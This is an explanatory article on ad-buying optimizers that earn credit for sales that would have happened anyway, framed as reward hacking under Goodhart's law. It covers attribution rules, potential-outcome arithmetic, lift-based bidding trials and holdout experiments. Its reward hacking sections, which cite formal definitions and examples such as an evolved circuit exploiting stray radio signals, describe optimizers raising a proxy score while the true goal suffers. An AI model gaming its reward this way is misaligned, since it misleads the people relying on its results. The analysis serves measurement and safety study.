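# Ad optimizers that inflate attributed success, and randomized holdouts as a check on reward hacking

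## Attributed success, caused success and reward hacking

An ad optimizer is software that decides which people see an advertiser's ads and how much to bid for each showing, adjusting those choices to raise a measured score. The score usually counts conversions, or outcomes the advertiser wants, such as purchases or sign-ups. No one can directly observe whether an ad caused a purchase, so advertising platforms use rules to credit purchases to ads. An optimizer can therefore raise its score by showing ads to people who were going to buy anyway. To find out how often this happens, an advertiser can run a randomized holdout, withholding the ads from a randomly chosen group and counting how many of its members still buy.

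Marketers treat this as a question of incrementality, the part of sales that advertising caused. *Guidelines for Incremental Measurement in Commerce Media* (Wakefield, 2025) gives joint guidance on it from two trade bodies, IAB Europe and the IAB in the United States. AI safety researchers study a similar failure called reward hacking, in which an AI system raises the score its designers chose without achieving what they wanted.

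### From ad to credited sale

Dana, an invented customer, has bought running shoes from the same shop for years. On Monday a banner ad for the shop appears beside a news article she is reading, but she does not click it. On Thursday, needing to replace her worn-out pair, she searches for the shop by name, clicks the sponsored link because it is at the top, and buys a pair for 80 dollars.

Google's *About attribution models* defines a last-click rule as one that gives all credit to the last ad clicked and the keyword behind it. Under this rule, the search ad gets credit for the whole sale and the banner gets none. The platform records one attributed conversion, meaning a conversion that a rule credits to an ad, whether or not the ad caused it. If Dana had skipped the sponsored link and typed in the shop's address, there would have been no click to credit. Google's *About view-through conversions*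 describes a rule for that case, which credits the last ad shown before the sale, provided the buyer interacted with none of the advertiser's ads. Google mostly keeps these sales out of its main conversions column, though advertisers can let automated bidding optimize for them in some app and YouTube campaigns.

Both rules need a time limit. According to Google's *About conversion windows*, search and display campaigns count conversions for 30 days unless the advertiser picks another window, and automated bidding optimizes for whatever window the advertiser chooses. A longer view-through window usually adds conversions to the report without any more purchases. Changing the definition of a click can also change the figures. In March 2026, Meta announced that only clicks on links would count toward click-through attribution, which had previously included likes, shares and saves, according to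 PPC Land's *Meta rewrites click attribution rules finally aligning with Google Analytics* (2026). Meta moved conversions that follow those other interactions to a separate category and did not change billing, according to Search Engine Land's *Meta introduces click and engage-through attribution updates*.

Google's default for most conversion actions is now a more elaborate rule, data-driven attribution, which divides the credit for a sale among several ads according to the account's past data. Rijo (2026), in *Explaining incrementality*, objects that all such rules divide credit among ads that preceded a purchase, and that none establishes that the purchase would not have happened without the ad. Automated bidding uses the conversions that the rule attributes to ads, so the choice of rule affects bids as well as reports.

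Gordon, Moakler and Zettelmeyer (2023), in *Predicted Incrementality by Experimentation (PIE) for Ad Measurement*, point out that last-click totals overstate the effect of ads aimed at people who would have bought anyway, and understate the effect of ads that persuaded someone but were shown outside the attribution window.

### Two potential outcomes for one person

Whether the search ad caused Dana's purchase depends on what she would have done without it. Chalasani, Buchalter and colleagues express this in the standard notation of causal statistics in *Counterfactual-based Incrementality Measurement in a Digital Ad-Buying Platform* (2017). For each person, Y(1) is 1 if she converts after seeing the ad and 0 if she does not. Y(0) is defined the same way for the case where she does not see the ad. The ad's effect on her is Y(1) − Y(0).

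Without the sponsored link, Dana would have clicked the ordinary search result below it and bought anyway. Her Y(1) and Y(0) are both 1, so the ad's effect is zero. A stranger who had never heard of the shop and buys because of the ad has a Y(1) of 1 and a Y(0) of 0. That sale is an incremental conversion, one that would not have happened without the ad. The two sales look alike in the platform's log. More tracking would not separate them, because one person cannot both see and not see the ad on the same Thursday. Statisticians call this the fundamental problem of causal inference.

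Averages are easier. In an example from Chalasani and colleagues, people who saw a campaign convert at 3%, and the same people would have converted at 2% without it. The campaign's average effect on them is 1 percentage point, and the 2% is their baseline rate. It is tempting to estimate the baseline from people who happened not to see the ads, but the optimizer passed those people over for a reason. Suppose, to add an invented figure, that they convert at 0.5%. The comparison then gives an apparent effect of 2.5 points, which splits into two parts:

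$$\underbrace{E[Y(1)\mid \text{saw}]-E[Y(0)\mid \text{did not see}]}_{2.5}=\underbrace{E[Y(1)\mid \text{saw}]-E[Y(0)\mid \text{saw}]}_{\text{effect of the ads: }1}+\underbrace{E[Y(0)\mid \text{saw}]-E[Y(0)\mid \text{did not see}]}_{\text{selection bias: }1.5}$$

Here E means the average over the group named after the bar. Selection bias is the difference between what the two groups would have done with no ads. Lewis and Wong (2018), in *Incrementality Bidding & Attribution*, trace it to marketers targeting their best prospects, rival advertisers competing for the same people, and people choosing when to be online and reachable by ads.

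Random assignment removes the second part. If a coin flip decides which of the targeted people see the ads, the flip is unrelated to anyone's readiness to buy. The two groups then have the same average Y(0), apart from chance differences, so the conversion rate in the withheld group estimates the baseline rate for both. The result is an average and doesn't show whether Dana in particular needed the ad.

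### Lift, non-incremental share and return on ad spend

Suppose the shop takes 200,000 people it would normally target, shows ads to a randomly chosen half, and holds out the rest. Using the rates above, 3,000 people who are shown ads buy, as do 2,000 in the holdout. The last-click rule credits 2,500 of the 3,000 purchases to the ads. Each order is worth 80 dollars and the ads cost 100,000 dollars. All these totals are invented.

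| Quantity | Formula | Arithmetic |
|---|---|---|
| Lift | conversion rate with ads − baseline rate | 3% − 2% = 1 percentage point |
| Lift as a percentage of the baseline | lift ÷ baseline rate | 1 ÷ 2 = 50% |
| Incremental conversions | conversions with ads − conversions in an equal-sized holdout | 3,000 − 2,000 = 1,000 |
| Non-incremental share | 1 − incremental conversions ÷ attributed conversions | 1 − 1,000 ÷ 2,500 = 60% |
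| Return on ad spend | value of attributed conversions ÷ ad spend | 2,500 × 80 ÷ 100,000 = 2 |
| Incremental return on ad spend | value of incremental conversions ÷ ad spend | 1,000 × 80 ÷ 100,000 = 0.8 |

These definitions, except for the non-incremental share, are essentially those in Google's *Understand your Conversion Lift based on users measurement data*. The shop's dashboard shows two dollars of sales for each dollar of advertising, but the ads caused only 80 cents of sales. Even an incremental return of 1 would have been a loss, because the shop also has to pay for the shoes. Under Lewis and Wong's break-even rule, an ad is worth buying only if the gross profit on the conversions it causes exceeds its cost. With a gross margin of 50%, the shop would need an incremental return of more than 2.

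Lift is easy to misread when it is given as a percentage. Lewis and Wong observe that 1,000 incremental conversions are worth the same to an advertiser whether the baseline is 1,000 conversions (a 100% lift) or 10,000 (a 10% lift).

The non-incremental share compares total caused sales with total credited sales, so it doesn't show which credited sales the ads caused. In the example, the rule left 500 purchases uncredited. If the ads caused some of those, more than 60% of the credited sales would have happened anyway. The share can also be negative. If the rule had credited only 800 sales, the share would be 1 − 1,000 ÷ 800, or −25%, meaning that the platform had claimed fewer sales than the ads caused.

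### Proxy rewards, Goodhart's law and reward hacking

A proxy reward is the measured score that an optimizer is trained or paid on in place of what its owner wants. The shop wants incremental conversions, but its optimizer is scored on attributed ones. Lewis and Wong describe this mismatch when they write that commercial ad-buying tools "optimize for the 'wrong' metric". *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) defines the proxy gap as the true reward minus the proxy reward. Dana's sale adds 1 to the attributed count and 0 to the incremental count, so its gap is −1. The persuaded stranger's sale has a gap of zero if the rule credits it.

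According to Goodhart's law, such a gap matters more once someone acts on the measure. The economist Charles Goodhart wrote in 1975, about monetary policy, that a statistical regularity tends to break down when people use it for control. The familiar wording, "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure", came later, and *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) traces it through Keith Hoskin to the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Hayman and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the law with exams. Marks rise with knowledge until students have enough at stake to cheat, and then marks rise without any gain in knowledge.

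Reward hacking is raising the proxy reward in ways that do not serve the goal it stands for. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) gave the first formal definition in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*. They call a proxy and a true reward hackable if one policy, or way of choosing actions, can score higher than another on the proxy but lower on the true reward. Their example is a cleaning robot in a house with three rooms that matter equally to the owner. If the owner rewards it only for the attic, a robot that cleans just the attic outscores one that cleans the bedroom and the kitchen, even though it cleans fewer rooms. If the reward covers the attic and the bedroom, no such reversal is possible, even though cleaning the kitchen still earns nothing.

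The shop's reward does allow a reversal. Suppose, again with invented figures, that every 100 ads shown to regular customers yield 10 attributed conversions, of which the ads caused 1. Every 100 ads shown to newcomers yield 3 attributed conversions, of which the ads caused 2. The shop has 20,000 ads to place.

| Policy | Attributed conversions | Incremental conversions | Non-incremental share |
|---|---|---|---|
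| Half to regulars, half to newcomers | 1,300 | 300 | 77% |
| All to regulars | 2,000 | 200 | 90% |

Moving every ad to the regulars cuts the sales caused by the ads by a third, but it raises the score by more than half because the optimizer gets credit for more sales that would have happened anyway.

The software doesn't need to know what it is doing for this to happen. One of the older cases that Skalse and colleagues cite is an electronic circuit, produced by simulated evolution, that was supposed to generate its own oscillating signal but instead picked up radio signals from nearby computers. *A Vocabulary for Multi-Agent Automated Research Systems* (2026) draws the same conclusion from the research literature, that the gap is a property of the proxy and not of the optimizer's intent. The optimizer also breaks no rules, since every sale it collects is a valid attributed conversion. *AI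 Finds A Way* (2026) separates cases where the reward itself is flawed from cases where an AI system exploits a bug in its surroundings, and the shop's optimizer is in the first group.

### Reward hacking or measurement bias?

A statistician might say that this is ordinary measurement bias and can be described without terms from AI safety. Last-click counts would overstate the effect of ads even if a person chose the audience once and never changed it. On this view, the shop just needs a better estimator.

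The objection is right about a fixed campaign, where the bias stays roughly constant and a shop that knows how large it is can correct the reports. But an optimizer changes the size of the bias. In the table above, the rule overcounts by 9 conversions per 100 ads for regulars and by 1 per 100 for newcomers under both policies. The total overcount still grows from 1,000 to 1,800 because the optimizer moves ads to regulars. A correction calculated under the first policy would therefore be wrong under the second.

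*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) generalizes this by writing a measure as the goal plus a discrepancy. Selecting for high values of the measure also selects for high values of the discrepancy. The harm depends on how the discrepancy is distributed. If it follows a normal curve, the harm is slight. If extreme discrepancies are common enough compared with extreme values of the goal, then among the highest values of the measure, a higher value goes with a worse result. In advertising, the discrepancy is largely people's prior readiness to buy. This readiness probably varies much more from person to person than the effect of an ad does, since ad effects are typically small, as Gordon and colleagues note.

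The ad case also fits one of the four mechanisms of Goodhart's law that David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant identified. In the causal version, as summarized in *The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for AI* (2020), the proxy and the goal are related but neither causes the other, so raising the proxy may leave the goal unchanged. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives the example of a language model's answers. Informative answers tend to be both long and good, but selecting for length produces longer answers that are no better. In the ad case, readiness to buy corresponds to informativeness, since it leads people both to click on a shop's ads and to buy its shoes.

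There is a more serious dispute over what counts as reward hacking. Skalse and colleagues prove that if policies may include chance, a proxy and a true reward can be unhackable only when one of them is constant. By that standard the ad case counts as hackable, but so does nearly every other proxy. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) proposes a narrower definition, which *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) calls less strict. Under this definition, the proxy and the true reward must be correlated under a reference policy, and reward hacking occurs only if optimizing the proxy leaves the true reward lower than it was under that policy.

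With the even split as the reference, the shop's optimizer meets this narrower definition too, since caused sales fell from 300 to 200. If it had instead found an audience that yielded 4,000 attributed conversions and 320 caused ones, the overcount would be far worse, but the shop would have gained 20 sales, so the definition would not apply. If the reference is no advertising, 200 caused sales are a gain, unless the ads cost more than the profit on those sales. The attributed count is not enough to tell whether the definition applies, because that depends on how many sales the ads caused under each policy.

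## How an optimizer learns to choose people who would have converted anyway

An ad optimizer can learn to favor a shop's regular customers without being instructed to, because it predicts who will convert after seeing an ad rather than whom the ad will persuade. It records what people did after seeing ads, predicts who will convert next, bids more to reach them, and learns from the results.

### From the log to the bid and back

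Many websites and apps auction their ad space one showing at a time. *Display Advertising with Real-Time Bidding (RTB) and Behavioural Targeting* (Wang, Zhang and Yuan, 2017) describes auctions that usually take place less than 100 milliseconds before the ad appears. Advertisers can leave the bidding to a demand-side platform, a company whose software bids for many advertisers. One such platform claimed to process 32 billion ad showings a day, far too many for people to review individually.

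Under a common type of contract, called cost per action, the advertiser pays the platform a fixed price for each attributed conversion. The platform buys the ad space with its own money and keeps the difference. Its software then works in a loop:

1. It logs each ad it shows, along with what it knows about the person and whether an attributed conversion followed.
2. It trains a model on the log to predict the chance that a given person will convert after seeing the ad.
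3. When a new auction opens, it multiplies that chance by the price per conversion and bids the result.
4. If it wins, it shows the ad. If the person then converts and the attribution rule credits the ad, the platform collects its price.
5. It adds the outcome to the log and retrains the model.

*Lift-Based Bidding in Ad Selection* (Xu, Shao and colleagues, 2016) describes the bidding formula in the third step as the industry's prevalent practice. If the advertiser pays 10 dollars per conversion and the model predicts a 21% chance of one, the platform bids 2.10 dollars. This is the right bid for the platform in a second-price auction, where the winner pays the runner-up's bid. A bidder in such an auction does best by bidding what the ad slot is worth to it, and a 21% chance of 10 dollars is worth 2.10 dollars.

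Most exchanges have since moved to first-price auctions, where the winner pays its own bid and so has a reason to bid a little less. But Moriwaki, Hayakawa and colleagues wrote in *A Real-World Implementation of Unbiased Lift-based Bidding System* (2022) that most demand-side platforms still bid according to predicted clicks and conversions.

Xu and colleagues point out that the platform should also multiply its bid by the chance that it will get the credit if the person converts. When several platforms advertise the same shop, last-touch attribution gives all the credit to whichever one showed the person the last ad. If two platforms are equally likely to be last, the person in the example is worth only $1.05 to each of them. An optimizer can therefore raise its score both by finding people who are about to buy and by being the last to show them an ad.

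### Loyal customers and browsers

Suppose a shop can advertise to two groups. Loyal customers convert at 20% without an ad and 21% with one. Browsers, who have visited the shop's site but never bought anything, convert at 4% without an ad and 8% with one. The shop can pay for 10,000 ads, one per person, and its attribution rule credits the ad for every conversion that follows it.

| | Loyal customers | Browsers |
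|---|---|---|
| Baseline rate | 20% | 4% |
| Conversion rate with the ad | 21% | 8% |
| Lift | 1 percentage point | 4 percentage points |
| Attributed conversions from 10,000 ads | 2,100 | 800 |
| Incremental conversions from 10,000 ads | 100 | 400 |
| Non-incremental share | about 95% | 50% |
| Platform's bid at 10 dollars per conversion | 2.10 dollars | 0.80 dollars |

The optimizer starts without estimates of these rates. Suppose it spreads its first 10,000 ads evenly between the two groups. The log records conversions from 1,050 of the 5,000 loyal customers and 400 of the 5,000 browsers, so the model learns to predict a 21% conversion rate for loyal customers and 8% for browsers. If rival advertisers bid about 1 dollar for anyone in either group, the platform now wins every auction for a loyal customer and loses every auction for a browser.

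The next 10,000 ads all go to loyal customers. Attributed conversions rise from 1,450 to 2,100, while incremental conversions fall from 250 to 100. Retraining does not change the targeting, because loyal customers keep converting at 21%, as the model predicted. The shop pays 21,000 dollars for 100 extra sales, or 210 dollars each. If the ads had gone to browsers, it would have paid 8,000 dollars for 400 extra sales, or 20 dollars each.

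The same thing can happen with other numbers. Write *b* for a person's baseline rate and *l* for the lift. The model predicts the conversion rate with the ad, which is *b* + *l*, so person 1 ranks above person 2 whenever

$$b_1+l_1>b_2+l_2,\quad\text{or equivalently}\quad b_1-b_2>l_2-l_1.$$

In the example, the baselines differ by 16 points and the lifts by 3, so loyal customers rank above browsers. Browsers would need a lift of more than 17 points to overtake them. When baseline rates vary much more than lifts do, ranking people by their conversion rate with the ad gives nearly the same order as ranking them by how likely they were to buy without it.

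A more accurate model would not help, because the predictions in the example were already exactly right. More data of the same kind would not help either, because the log does not record which sales an ad caused. If newcomers never bought without the ad but bought 21% of the time with it, the optimizer would bid 2.10 dollars for them, the same as for the loyal customers. Yet the ad would cause all of the newcomers' purchases and only one in 21 of the purchases by loyal customers.

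The model has no record of people who did not see the ad. In the campaigns that Xu and colleagues examined, usually more than 90% of conversions came from people to whom the platform had shown none of the advertiser's ads. Conversion models at the time typically learned only from ads that people had seen or clicked, so they did not use most of this information.

The loop also limits what the model can learn about how people respond when they see ads. A platform observes the effects of its ads only in the auctions it wins, so once it stops winning auctions for certain people, it stops collecting new evidence about how they respond. Moriwaki and colleagues explain that people who attract high bids are overrepresented in the training data. A model trained on this data may fit them closely but make poor predictions about everyone else.

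### Why a platform would not bid on lift

Xu and colleagues proposed bidding in proportion to a person's predicted lift. A small example shows why a platform might refuse. The advertiser pays 100 dollars per conversion. One person has a 3% chance of converting without the ad and a 4% chance with it, and another has a 0.1% chance without it and a 2% chance with it. Under the usual formula, the platform bids 4 dollars for the first person and 2 dollars for the second. The highest rival bid for each is 3.50 dollars, so the platform wins only the first person.

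| | Usual bids (4 and 2 dollars) | Lift-based bids (2 and 3.80 dollars) |
|---|---|---|
| Who sees the ad | the likelier buyer | the more persuadable person |
| Expected conversions for the advertiser | 0.04 + 0.001 = 0.041 | 0.03 + 0.02 = 0.05 |
| Platform's expected revenue | 4 dollars | 2 dollars |
| Platform's cost for the ad space | 3.50 dollars | 3.50 dollars |
| Platform's expected profit | 0.50 dollars | −1.50 dollars |

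With lift-based bids, the advertiser gets 22% more conversions and expects to pay half as much for them. The platform goes from a small profit to a loss, because its revenue depends on how many of the people who see its ads convert, including those who would have converted without seeing an ad.

Xu and colleagues also proved that the advertiser's gain does not depend on these particular numbers. Suppose two bidders compete for the same people on behalf of the same advertiser. The value-based bidder, which follows the usual formula, bids α times each person's conversion rate with the ad, *p*. The lift-based bidder bids β times the lift, *l*. The lift-based bidder wins a person when β*l* > α*p*, which is the same as

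$$\frac{l}{p}>\frac{\alpha}{\beta}.$$

The ratio *l*/*p* is the fraction of a person's conversion rate that the ad causes. It is 1/21 for the loyal customers above and 1/2 for the browsers. Everyone the lift-based bidder wins has a higher ratio than anyone the value-based bidder wins. So if the attribution rule credits both bidders with the same number of conversions, the lift-based bidder must have caused more of them. The same reasoning shows that it also pays more for ad space per credited conversion. The proof assumes that each bidder knows the true rates, but in practice a platform has to estimate them.

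### A blind test on Yahoo's ad platform

Logs don't contain anyone's true lift, so a lift-based bidder has to estimate it. Xu and colleagues trained one model on people from the whole population, including those who had seen no ads. To estimate a person's lift, they ran the model once with the new ad added to the person's history and once without it, then subtracted the second result from the first. They also scaled up the lift-based bids, because lifts are much smaller than conversion rates and bids of lift times the price per conversion would have won almost no auctions.

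About a decade ago, researchers ran a blind test of lift-based bidding on Yahoo's demand-side platform. They split users at random into three equal groups. The first group got a passive bidder that always bid zero, so it was in effect a randomized holdout from the platform's ads. The second got a value-based bidder, and the third got a lift-based bidder. Five advertisers each divided their budget equally between the value-based and lift-based bidders, which spent it all within a week. The researchers counted all conversions in each group, credited or not, for three weeks from the start of the campaign.

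| Advertiser | Passive bidder | Value-based bidder | Lift-based bidder | Credited to each active bidder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 642 | 714 (+11.2%) | 826 (+28.7%) | 50 |
| 2 | 823 | 896 (+8.9%) | 980 (+19.1%) | 80 |
| 3 | 1,438 | 1,477 (+2.7%) | 1,509 (+4.9%) | 240 |
| 4 | 1,892 | 2,016 (+6.6%) | 2,471 (+30.6%) | 200 |
| 5 | 5,610 | 6,708 (+19.6%) | 8,291 (+47.8%) | 500 |

The percentages are increases over the passive group. For Advertiser 1, value-based bidding produced 72 incremental conversions and lift-based bidding produced 184 for the same money. Across the five advertisers, lift-based bidding produced 1.8 to 4.7 times as many incremental conversions as value-based bidding.

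Last-touch attribution necessarily credited the two bidders equally in every campaign, because they had equal budgets and the advertiser paid a fixed price per credited conversion. An advertiser looking only at credited conversions would therefore have had no reason to prefer either bidder, even for Advertiser 4, where one caused 579 conversions and the other 124.

The test is weaker evidence that attribution inflates an optimizer's results, because the results varied by advertiser. The rule credited the value-based bidder with 240 conversions for Advertiser 3 when it had caused only 39, a non-incremental share of 84%. But for Advertisers 1 and 5, the rule credited fewer conversions than even the value-based bidder had caused, although that bidder was still spending money on the wrong people.

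Some of the differences could also be luck. For Advertiser 3, the two active bidders were only 32 conversions apart. If conversions are independent, chance would typically produce a difference of about 55 between groups of that size. The gaps for Advertisers 4 and 5, at 455 and 1,583 conversions, are far too large to be luck.

As the proof predicted, the platform paid for the improvement. Its revenue was the same from both bidders, but the lift-based bidder spent more on ad space, from 1.2% more for Advertiser 3 to 37.8% more for Advertiser 2. Each showing cost 2.6% to 16.5% less, which Xu and colleagues attribute to the lift-based bidder not competing for the likely buyers whom other bidders wanted. But it needed more showings to reach the same number of credited conversions.

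Moriwaki and colleagues argue that the method's estimates of lift are biased because it learns from the logs of past campaigns, in which earlier targeting determined who saw ads. They also argue that billing rules hinder wider use. Advertisers could pay for lift directly, but lift always has to be estimated, and an advertiser and a platform might not agree on the estimate. They then built a bidder that combines predicted lift with predicted clicks, so that a platform could profit from it under existing contracts.

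### Whom a platform picks in practice

The Yahoo test compared group totals, while *Incentive Misalignments in Programmatic Advertising* (Frick, Belo and Telang, 2023) looked more closely at the consumers a platform targeted. The study was a randomized experiment with 208,538 people in a retargeting campaign, which shows ads to people who have already dealt with the advertiser online, for example by visiting its site. The platform targeted people who were more likely to buy, as its contract encouraged. The researchers found no evidence that the ads worked better on people with higher baseline purchase rates, and they estimated that the platform's choices reduced the advertiser's profit.

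In their theoretical model, choosing likely buyers is harmless if lift rises with the baseline rate. The people most likely to buy are then also the ones most worth advertising to, so the platform and the firm want the same audience. Selecting likely buyers therefore doesn't prove that the optimizer is wasting money. In the invented example, the loyal customers were a bad choice because their lift was a quarter of the browsers'.

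### When the publisher chooses the audience

The publisher, meaning the site or app that shows the ads, can also steer them toward likely buyers. Publishers do not have to accept the highest bid. They can adjust bids using what they know about each visitor, such as browsing history, and they seldom share all of that information with advertisers. *Attribution and Compensation Design in Online Advertising* (Huang, 2024) models what happens when an advertiser pays a publisher each time an ad is shown but bases its future bids on attribution.

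In Huang's simplest example, a publisher has two kinds of user, A and B, in equal numbers. User A always converts, with or without the ad. User B converts half the time with the ad and never without it. Only the publisher can tell them apart, so the advertiser has to make one bid for both. The advertiser uses last-touch attribution, and the publisher's ad is always the last one seen. In each round, the advertiser bids $4 times the attributed conversion rate from the previous round.

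| Who sees the ad in round 1 | Attributed conversion rate | Bid in round 2 | Incremental conversions per 100 ads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only A | 100% | 4 dollars | 0 |
| A and B | 75% | 3 dollars | 25 |
| Only B | 50% | 2 dollars | 50 |
| No one | no data | 2 dollars | none |

The advertiser bids more as the ads become less useful. A publisher that wants high bids may do best by showing the ad only to A, on whom it has no effect. If the publisher shows the ad only to B, the advertiser bids no more than it would have with no data. Economists call this moral hazard, which arises when someone acts on another party's behalf but has different interests and cannot be fully observed.

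The publisher in this example can behave this way without misreporting anything or planning to exploit the advertiser. Huang notes that software designed to maximize a publisher's long-term revenue can arrive at the same behavior by itself. A publisher could also misreport. *Beyond Last-Click* (2025) models platforms that report their own part in a sale and proves that last-click attribution does not always make honest reporting their best strategy. It proposes a rule under which a platform's credit depends only on what the other platforms report.

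Huang's full model repeats the example over many rounds with several publishers. For each user, a publisher weighs what the advertiser pays now, what it could earn by showing a different ad, and how the result will change the advertiser's later bids. Huang proves that these long-run incentives are equivalent to a simple contract. Under last-touch attribution, it is as if the advertiser paid the publisher the following amount for each ad shown:

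$$(1-\eta)\,b+\eta\,\frac{b}{r}\,C$$

Here *b* is the long-run bid, *r* is the attributed conversion rate, and *C* is 1 if the publisher gets credit for a conversion and 0 otherwise. The first term is a payment per showing, and the second is a payment per attributed conversion. The weight η is larger when publishers care more about future rounds and when bids respond more strongly to attribution. If the publisher values future income as much as present income, the bidding rule in the example makes η equal to 1, so the first term is zero and the second is 4 dollars per attributed conversion. Even if the advertiser agreed to pay per showing, its automated bidding has made attributed conversions the publisher's reward.

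### Huang's payment rule

Huang then finds that, under certain conditions, the contract that earns the advertiser the most pays a publisher only if a user converts after seeing the ad on that publisher alone. If two publishers both showed the ad to someone who converted, the advertiser pays neither.

If few other advertisers want a user, that person is likely to be cheap to reach on every site, so several publishers will probably show them the ad. When several do, the advertiser can infer that the space was cheap and that it didn't need to pay much. If it refuses to pay in those cases, it can use the savings to offer more for users who are expensive to reach and are likely to see the ad through only one publisher.

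In 2023, Huang ran a seven-day experiment with an online service provider, placing random bids with two large publishers. The data covered 117,905 users who visited both publishers' sites. The costs of reaching a given user on the two sites were positively correlated, as the argument requires. Huang fitted the model to these data and simulated the advertiser's return on investment (profit divided by budget) under different rules.

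| Rule | Simulated return on investment |
|---|---|
| Pay only a publisher that showed the ad alone | 146.6% |
| First-touch attribution | 122.6% |
| Last-touch attribution | 121.1% |
| Linear attribution, with equal credit for all publishers involved | 110.3% |
| Shapley attribution | 110.2% |
| Causal attribution | 109.5% |

Huang puts the gain over standard methods at roughly 20 to 40%. The figure comes from a simulation in a September 2024 draft, and the experiment tested random bids, not the payment rule itself.

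Surprisingly, causal attribution produced a lower return in the simulation than last-touch attribution. Causal attribution estimates how much each publisher's ad raised the conversion rate and gives credit accordingly, while last-touch attribution doesn't try to measure effects. But a rule that better measures what ads did can still be a worse way to pay publishers. Huang's explanation is that causal attribution credits every publisher involved in a sale, while the most profitable rule pays none of them when there is more than one.

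Economists have not settled how the rules compare. *Beyond the Last Touch*, an earlier theoretical study, found that last-touch attribution gives publishers too strong an incentive to show ads and often lowers advertisers' profits. In that model, advertisers do better with the Shapley value, which averages what each publisher adds across the possible combinations of publishers. Huang's simulation ranks last-touch above the Shapley value, but it is based on one campaign with two publishers.

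Huang's estimated gain also has little to do with people who would have converted anyway. Huang counted a visit to the advertiser's site as a conversion because there were too few purchases to analyze, and none of the 5,740 users who saw no ad visited the site. Publishers therefore had no conversions to claim that would have happened without ads, and the simulated gain came from spending less on cheap ad space. The new payment rule would not solve the problem in the example with users A and B. That example has only one publisher, so every conversion by user A follows an ad from that publisher alone, and the advertiser would pay for all of them.

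## Deciding whether existing data can settle the question

An optimizer that favors likely buyers still picks the right people if lift rises with the baseline rate. A shop that could establish this from its own records would not need an experiment to check its targeting. It might also try to estimate lift from its logs by correcting for differences between people who saw the ads and people who did not. When researchers checked both approaches against randomized experiments, targeting likely buyers sometimes worked well, but correcting the logs mostly failed.

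### When likely buyers are also persuadable

Suppose an ad raises everyone's chance of buying by a tenth, from 10% to 11% for regular customers and from 2% to 2.2% for occasional ones. Showing 10,000 ads to regulars causes 100 extra sales, and showing 10,000 to occasional customers causes 20, so an optimizer that favors likely buyers makes the right choice. Its reports are still inflated, because 1,000 of the 1,100 sales that follow ads to regulars would have happened anyway. The relationship between baseline rates and lift can show a shop whether it is advertising to the right people, but not how much the ads are worth.

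The effect need not be proportional. Athey, Keleher and Spiess (2024), in *Machine Learning Who to Nudge*, use a model in which a treatment adds the same amount, β, to everyone's log-odds. (The odds are the chance of converting divided by the chance of not converting, and the log-odds are their logarithm.) For a person with baseline rate *b*, this gives

$$\text{lift}=\frac{1}{1+\frac{1-b}{b}\,e^{-\beta}}-b.$$

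With β set to 0.5 for illustration, the lift rises and then falls:

| Baseline rate | Rate with the treatment | Lift |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.6% | 0.6 points |
| 5% | 8.0% | 3.0 points |
| 20% | 29.2% | 9.2 points |
| 50% | 62.2% | 12.2 points |
| 80% | 86.8% | 6.8 points |
| 95% | 96.9% | 1.9 points |

Someone with a 1% chance of converting is too far from buying for a small push to matter much, and someone with a 95% chance has little room to improve. If this model held for an ad whose audience all had baseline rates below about 40%, the most likely buyers would be the best targets. But the model doesn't always hold. In the previous section, the browsers had a lower baseline rate than the loyal customers but a larger lift.

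*Causal Decision Making and Causal Effect Estimation Are Not the Same* (Fernández-Loría and Provost, 2021) explains that predicted outcomes can reasonably replace estimated lifts when outcomes and lifts are correlated, outcomes are easier to estimate than lifts, and the predictions are used only to rank people. If outcomes are much easier to estimate, a moderate correlation may be enough.

Under these conditions, ranking groups by predicted outcome can even be more accurate than ranking them by estimated lift, because lift estimates are noisy. Suppose an advertiser must choose between two groups whose true lifts are 0.3 and 0.2 percentage points, and a small experiment measures each lift with a standard error of 0.2 points. The estimates will put the groups in the wrong order about 36% of the time. If the baseline rates measured from the logs are 6% and 4%, with almost no error, ranking by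 baseline gets the order right every time. But if the lifts were reversed, that ranking would always be wrong, and collecting more logs would not reveal the mistake.

Fernández-Loría and Provost used data that the advertising company Criteo released from a randomized experiment with 13,979,592 users, 85% of whom were assigned to see ads. They trained two decision trees, which are models that sort people into groups by their characteristics. One predicted lift, using 80% of the data. The other predicted who would convert without an ad, using only the untreated users in that 80%. They then ranked the remaining users by each tree's scores. Because ads had been assigned at random, the researchers could estimate the conversion rate that would result from advertising only to the top-ranked tenth, fifth or any other fraction. The tree trained only on untreated users did at least as well at every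 fraction, although the lift tree had more than six times as much training data.

*Causal Post-Processing of Predictive Models* (Fernández-Loría, Hou and colleagues, 2024) later used the same data to test whether a small experiment could improve such a ranking. It started with scores for how likely people were to visit a website without advertising, and tried several ways to correct them using experiments with 10,000 to 250,000 users. None of the corrected scores ranked people by lift better than the originals, and some ranked them worse. Corrections to a cruder score, a single characteristic of each user, did help once the experiment was large enough.

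The small experiments were more useful for estimating the size of the lifts. A score for website visits is on the wrong scale for estimating how many sales an ad will cause. With 40,000 experimental users, rescaling the scores cut the error in estimated lift by about 70% compared with assuming that everyone had the same lift, while a lift model built from the experiment alone cut it by nearly 60%.

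Both papers rely on one company's data, so they show that predicted outcomes can rank people well, but not that they usually do. Showing even this required random assignment. An advertiser with only the untreated users' records could have built the same scores but could not have known how good they were.

### Purchases and clicks at Meta

A much broader test comes from Meta, where many advertisers set the delivery system to optimize for purchases on their own websites. Meta uses records of those purchases to predict who is likely to buy, and spends the advertiser's budget on those people. Wernerfelt, Tuchman and colleagues (2024), in *Estimating the Value of Offsite Tracking Data to Advertisers*, point out that Meta "could just show the ad to people who were already going to purchase".

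For one week in the fall of 2021, the researchers ran two experiments inside each of 70,909 live campaigns. One used 5% of the campaign's audience and budget and kept optimizing for purchases. The other used a separate 5% and optimized for clicks on the ad. Each experiment had its own randomized holdout of 10%, because the two systems pick different people. The researchers counted purchases in every group, even when the system was optimizing for clicks.

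With purchase optimization, the median campaign paid $38.16 per incremental customer. Switching to click optimization would lose it 6.2 incremental customers per $1,000 spent, raising the cost of each by 31% to $49.93. The researchers estimate that about 90% of campaigns did better with purchase optimization. Ads optimized for purchases also produced more customers per dollar in a one-week check six months later.

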